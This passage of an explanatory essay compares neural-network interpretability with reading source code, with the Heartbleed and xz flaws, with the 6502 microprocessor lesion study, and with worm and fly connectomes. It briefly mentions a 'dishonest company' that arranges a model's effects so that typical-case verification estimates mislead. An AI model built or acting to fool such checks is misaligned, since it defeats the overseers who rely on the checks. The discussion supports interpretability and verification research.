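So far, the method has worked only on very simple networks. The transformers had one attention layer and no MLPs, and the researchers couldn't do much to shorten the part of the proof about copying. The proofs also gave them no fundamentally new insights into the models. Later, Wilson Wu and colleagues applied the approach to small networks that had learned operations from group theory, such as combining two ways of reordering a list.

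The main obstacle to proofs about larger models is the accumulation of small unexplained effects. A strict proof has to assume the worst case, in which these effects add up to much more than they usually do. Gross and colleagues suggest giving up strict proof and estimating the typical total instead. Such an estimate could cover larger networks, but it would be unreliable if somebody had arranged the effects on purpose, as the dishonest company did with its random numbers.

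## Source code, chips and brains as comparisons

Most developers read the source code of the programs they work on but never prove anything about them. People who compare neural networks with ordinary software often assume that reading the code is enough to understand it. For example, Steven Byrnes thought that the Linux kernel's developers could usually explain its behaviour quickly and that bugs rarely take years to understand, but he gave no figures for either claim in *Thoughts on "AI is easy to control" by Pope & Belrose*.

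### How much time developers spend reading

Xia, Bao and colleagues (2018), in *Measuring program comprehension*, recorded what 78 professional developers did on their computers during 3,148 working hours on seven real projects. The recordings covered web browsers and document editors as well as programming tools. The researchers sorted the activity into navigation, editing, comprehension and everything else. Comprehension, which included reading tutorials and inspecting a paused program, took up about 58% of the time.

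So even developers who maintain a program and have its source code spend most of their working time trying to understand it. This doesn't refute Byrnes, because the study measured the share of working time, not the time per question. A developer could spend those hours on 60 questions that take under five minutes each, or on a single question. Senior developers spent a significantly smaller share of their time on comprehension than junior ones, which fits Byrnes's assumption that the person answering already knows the code, though they may also have had different work to do. The recordings predate AI coding assistants, so the share may be different today.

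Comments are a poor sign that code is easy to follow. *Put The Code Back in Code Comprehension Study* (2026) found that they tend to appear in long, complex code that is hard to read, perhaps because developers mostly write comments where they expect a reader to struggle. The same study found that earlier measures of comprehension correlate strongly with the number of lines in a method, so some of their results may just reflect length.

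### Flaws that stayed in public code for years

Byrnes was writing about behaviour that somebody has already noticed. Having the source code is much less of a guarantee when nobody knows there is anything to explain.

The encryption library OpenSSL contained a flaw called Heartbleed from March 2012 to April 2014. A computer could send a server a short message to check that their connection was still open, along with a number giving the message's length. The server sent back that many bytes without checking the number. If someone sent one byte and claimed to have sent 60,000, the reply contained that byte and nearly 60,000 more from the server's memory, which could include passwords. Hundreds of thousands of secure websites were running the flawed version, and anyone could read its source code. Although the flaw was easy to explain and the repair was little more than a comparison of two lengths,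 it took two years for a researcher at Google and a team at the Finnish company Codenomicon to find it independently.

The xz backdoor was deliberate, and reading the program's ordinary source code would not have revealed it. Most Linux systems include xz, a set of compression tools. Somebody using the name Jia Tan contributed to the project for more than two years, became a maintainer, and put a backdoor into two versions released in February and March 2024. The malicious machine code was hidden in files that looked like test data. Part of the script that extracted it was in the release packages but not in the public code repository. On some systems, the backdoor would have let the holder of a secret key run commands through SSH, the standard program for remote logins.

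Andres Freund, a Microsoft engineer, was measuring the speed of a database when he noticed that SSH was using a surprising amount of processor time on failed logins, which took about 0.8 seconds instead of 0.3. He traced the delay to xz and published his findings on 29 March, before the two versions had reached most stable Linux releases. He knew which files to read only after measuring the running program.

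AI systems have since found much older flaws. In April 2026, Anthropic reported that its model Claude Mythos Preview had found a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system whose developers are known for auditing their code, and a 16-year-old flaw in the video software FFmpeg. According to Anthropic, automated testing tools had run the faulty line of FFmpeg five million times without catching it.

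These are famous cases, so they can't show how common such flaws are, and Byrnes may well be right that really puzzling bugs are rare. But Heartbleed took two years to find, even though it could then be explained in minutes. Anyone who reports how long an analysis took should therefore say whether the analyst knew what to look for. Byrnes's comparison between "apple" and the Linux kernel is fair in this respect, since in both cases somebody has already identified the behaviour. But it is little guide to how the two compare when an auditor has to search for an unknown behaviour.

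### Whether people understand simple models

A person can take in all of a small model at once, which might seem to avoid the problem. *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (2021), by Forough Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues, reports experiments that tested this with 3,800 participants. They estimated the prices of New York apartments with help from a linear model, which computes a weighted sum of an apartment's properties. The model used either two properties or eight, and some participants saw its weights while others saw only its estimate.

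Participants who could see the weights of a model that used two properties were better at predicting its estimates, but they did not follow its advice more closely. People who saw the weights were worse at noticing and correcting the model's large mistakes, apparently because they had too much information to take in. For example, the model overpriced an apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms.

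The weights show that the model adds a fixed amount for each bathroom, but not whether anyone would pay that much for a third bathroom in a one-bedroom apartment. To notice the model's mistake, a person has to know something about apartments and be thinking about them. The participants were ordinary people recruited online, and estate agents might have done better with the same weights.

Decision trees have a different problem as they grow. Suppose a lender accepts anyone who has both documents from at least one of ten pairs, such as a payslip and a letter from the employer. A tree has to check one document at a time, so the first pair can fail in two ways: either the payslip is missing or only the letter is. The tree needs a separate copy of all the remaining checks for each of these cases. If a tree for some number of pairs has n endings, adding another pair gives it 2n + 1. One pair needs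 3 endings, two pairs need 7, and ten pairs need 2,047.

A clerk could still explain any single refusal. But someone given only the tree would have to notice that hundreds of its branches are copies of each other before they could recover the lender's one-sentence rule.

### A processor with every transistor visible

In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, Jonas and Kording (2017) applied neuroscience methods to a system that engineers already understand completely. They chose the MOS 6502, a 1970s processor used in early home computers and, in a nearly identical version, the Atari games console. An earlier project had dissolved the chip's packaging, photographed the silicon under a microscope, and traced the connections between 3,510 transistors. The resulting simulation can run real games and shows the state of every transistor and the voltage on every wire.

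Students of electrical engineering learn how such a chip works. It fetches an instruction from memory, decodes it, and switches on the parts that carry it out, such as a circuit that adds two numbers. These parts are made of logic gates, which are made of transistors. Jonas and Kording wanted to know whether standard analyses of brain data would produce anything like this description. They used the start-up of three games, Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall, as the chip's "behaviours".

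"Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?" describes an experiment that disabled a simulated chip's transistors one at a time, much as neuroscientists study the effects of brain damage, and checked whether each of three games still drew its first picture. Disabling any one of 1,565 transistors made no difference, and disabling any one of 1,560 others stopped all three games. Another 186 transistors each stopped only one game, which could mislead a researcher into concluding that some of them were specifically responsible for Donkey Kong.

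The chip has no such thing. Suppose that one game adds 3 and 4 while it starts up, and another adds 7 and 9. In binary, the second sum requires the adder to carry a digit and the first does not. A fault in the carrying circuit would therefore stop only the second game, although the circuit has nothing to do with games. (The sums are invented, but Jonas and Kording give the same kind of explanation.)

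Their other methods also produced results that looked like real findings about brains.

| Method | Result | What engineers know |
|---|---|---|
| Sort transistors by their connections | Several types | There is only one physical type |
| Compare each transistor's activity with the brightness of the last pixel | Some transistors strongly "prefer" certain levels | The examples examined have no direct role in brightness |
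| Average the activity in each region | Rhythms similar to those in brains | The rhythms are by-products of the computation |
| Test whether one region's past activity helps predict another's | In Pitfall, no influence from the accumulator, which holds results, on the other registers | There is such an influence |
| Reduce all the activity to six signals | Some match the clock and the switch between reading and writing memory | Both are real, but they explain little about how the chip computes |

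The study annoyed some neuroscientists. In Science News' *What Donkey Kong can tell us about how to study the brain*, Terrence Sejnowski of the Salk Institute calls the comparison "provocative, but misleading". Brains have spare circuits that can take over from damaged ones, and their connections change as they learn. A processor can also run any number of programs, whereas in a brain "the software is the hardware". Anthony Zador of Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory was more sympathetic and said the paper expressed what most thoughtful people in the field believed but had not said out loud.

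Sejnowski makes a good point about software. Someone who wants to know how Donkey Kong works should disassemble the game rather than study the transistors. Trained weights are more like the game than the chip in this respect, since the same hardware can run any network. But the objection doesn't vindicate the methods, because Jonas and Kording were asking how the chip works, and the methods didn't reveal that either.

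The experiment was also narrow. The researchers simulated only the start of each game and used what they call "classic" methods. They suggest that they could have learned more by controlling exactly which instructions the chip was running. They could also have searched for an adder if they had known that processors contain one. An engineer with the same wiring diagram would have known to look for it.

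*The Giant Hippocampus* (2026) draws the same lesson and applies it to AI. It argues that interpretability researchers repeat the mistake when they use attention maps, probes, or activation patching, which copies activations from one run of a network into another. The criticism is fair for a probe that only finds a correlation, but less fair for the best experiments that intervene on a network. Disabling a transistor shows only that something broke, whereas the swap of Texas for California in Claude 3.5 Haiku produced the capital that the researchers' explanation predicted, a test that a wrong explanation would probably have failed.

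### What the wiring of a worm predicts

In 1986, biologists published a nearly complete wiring diagram of the nervous system of the roundworm *C. elegans*. The worm is usually a hermaphrodite with 302 neurons, fewer than the number of transistors in the 6502. More than three decades later, *Novel Technological Advances in Functional Connectomics in C. elegans* concluded that the wiring still could not predict how the whole system produces behaviour, although it had helped with more limited tasks, such as suggesting what a particular neuron might do.

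A brain's wiring diagram, or connectome, leaves out much of what an artificial network's weights contain. It shows which neurons connect and at how many points, but often not how strong a connection is or whether it excites or inhibits the receiving neuron. An AI researcher with the same information would know which neurons were connected but would have to guess the weights.

Randi, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Neural signal propagation atlas of Caenorhabditis elegans*, directly measured how neurons in the worm affect one another. They bred worms with neurons that respond to light, activated one neuron at a time, and filmed a fluorescent marker of activity in the others. They then compared the results with a model built from the wiring diagram. Responses tended to be stronger between neurons for which the model predicted a large response, but overall its predictions were less accurate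 than guessing the average every time (R² was below zero).

The researchers then fitted the strength and sign of every connection in the model to the measurements. The model's predictions improved but remained poor, so missing weights could not be the whole explanation. Neurons also release chemicals that drift to other neurons without passing through a connection in the diagram. In mutant worms that largely lack this kind of signalling, the wiring predicted the responses somewhat better.

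More recent models use activity data as well as wiring. *A data-driven biology-based network model reproduces C. elegans premotor neural dynamics* (2025) covers a small core of neurons involved in moving forwards and backwards. Left alone, the simulated neurons settle into a state that favours forward movement, which is consistent with an earlier finding about the worm. This is an advance on a much smaller question than how the whole worm behaves.

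### What the wiring of a fly predicts

*Neuronal wiring diagram of an adult brain* (Dorkenwald, Matsliah and colleagues, 2024) presents the first wiring diagram of a complete adult fly brain, with 139,255 neurons and about 54.5 million synapses, or connection points, between them. The map leaves out electrical synapses because the images are not sharp enough to show them. Software predicted which chemical each neuron uses to send signals.

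In *A Drosophila computational brain model reveals sensorimotor processing*, Shiu, Sterne and colleagues (2024) turned this map into a simple simulation. Each simulated neuron adds up its inputs, which fade with time, and fires when the total reaches a threshold. The researchers took the connections from the map and nearly everything else from earlier experiments. They had to set only one number themselves, the effect of a single synapse.

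The researchers used the simulation to predict which types of neuron would make a fly extend its proboscis, the mouthpart it feeds with. They then used light to activate 106 types in real flies. Of the 11 types the simulation had picked out, 10 made the fly extend its proboscis, as did 4 of the other 95. The simulation was therefore right about 101 of the 106 types, but predicting that none would work would have been right about 92. The better evidence is that the simulation found 10 of the 14 effective types with only one false alarm. The wiring clearly mattered too. Simulated sugar-sensing neurons always activated the motor neuron for feeding, but when the researchers shuffled the connection strengths, this happened in only 1 of 100 simulations.

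Some of the failures have plausible causes. Neurons in the simulation are silent until something excites them, so inhibiting a silent neuron has no effect. This could explain why the simulation missed a neuron type called Phantom, which may trigger feeding in a real fly by inhibiting another inhibitory neuron. The simulation also ignores slower chemical signals, which another missed type seems to need.

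The fly's wiring gave better predictions than the worm's partly because the question was easier. Shiu and colleagues asked a yes-or-no question about a well-studied path from taste to movement, and warned that their predicted firing rates were unlikely to be accurate, whereas Randi and colleagues asked how strongly any neuron in the worm affects any other. Wiring has also helped researchers study the fly's visual system. Lappalainen, Tschopp and colleagues (2024), in *Connectome-constrained networks predict neural activity across the fly visual system*, used it to predict neurons' activity. Seung (2024), in *Predicting visual function by interpreting a neuronal wiring diagram*, inferred from it that several types of cell detect the orientation of edges, a prediction that had not yet been tested experimentally.

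The same wiring map can support opposite readings on larger questions. Some researchers noticed that short paths connect almost any two neurons in the fly brain, which suggests that signals could spread widely. *The fly connectome reveals a path to the effectome* instead found that small, independent groups of neurons best describe the activity the wiring would produce, with little spread between groups. It concluded that researchers will have to stimulate neurons and measure what happens.

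### What it costs to measure a brain

Dorkenwald and colleagues estimate that manually correcting the software's tracing of the fly's neurons took about 33 person-years. At the same rate per neuron, a human brain would take about 20 million person-years. Better software should greatly reduce that number, but human neurons are larger and have more connections, which would increase it.

The result describes one fly. *A consensus cell type atlas from multiple connectomes* (2023) compared that fly's map with a partial map of another's and found that the strong connections were largely the same, but connection strengths varied surprisingly. The most common type of cell in a region needed for learning was almost twice as numerous in one fly as in the other. By contrast, every downloaded copy of a language model has the same weights, so different researchers can study the same network.

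Measuring activity also takes a lot of time and many animals. Randi and colleagues held 113 worms still and recorded each for up to 40 minutes, or at most about 75 hours in total. The recordings covered 23,433 pairs of neurons, two thirds of the possible pairs in the worm's head. The responses varied between worms and between attempts, sometimes changing from excitation to inhibition.

If an artificial network had 188 neurons, the number in the worm's head, a researcher could run it once unaltered and then once with each neuron altered, recording every activation. On the same input, those 189 runs would measure the effect of every neuron on every other one. They would take well under a second on a laptop, and repeating them would give the same results. Researchers therefore spend almost all of the few hours they need to explain one answer from a language model on interpreting the measurements.
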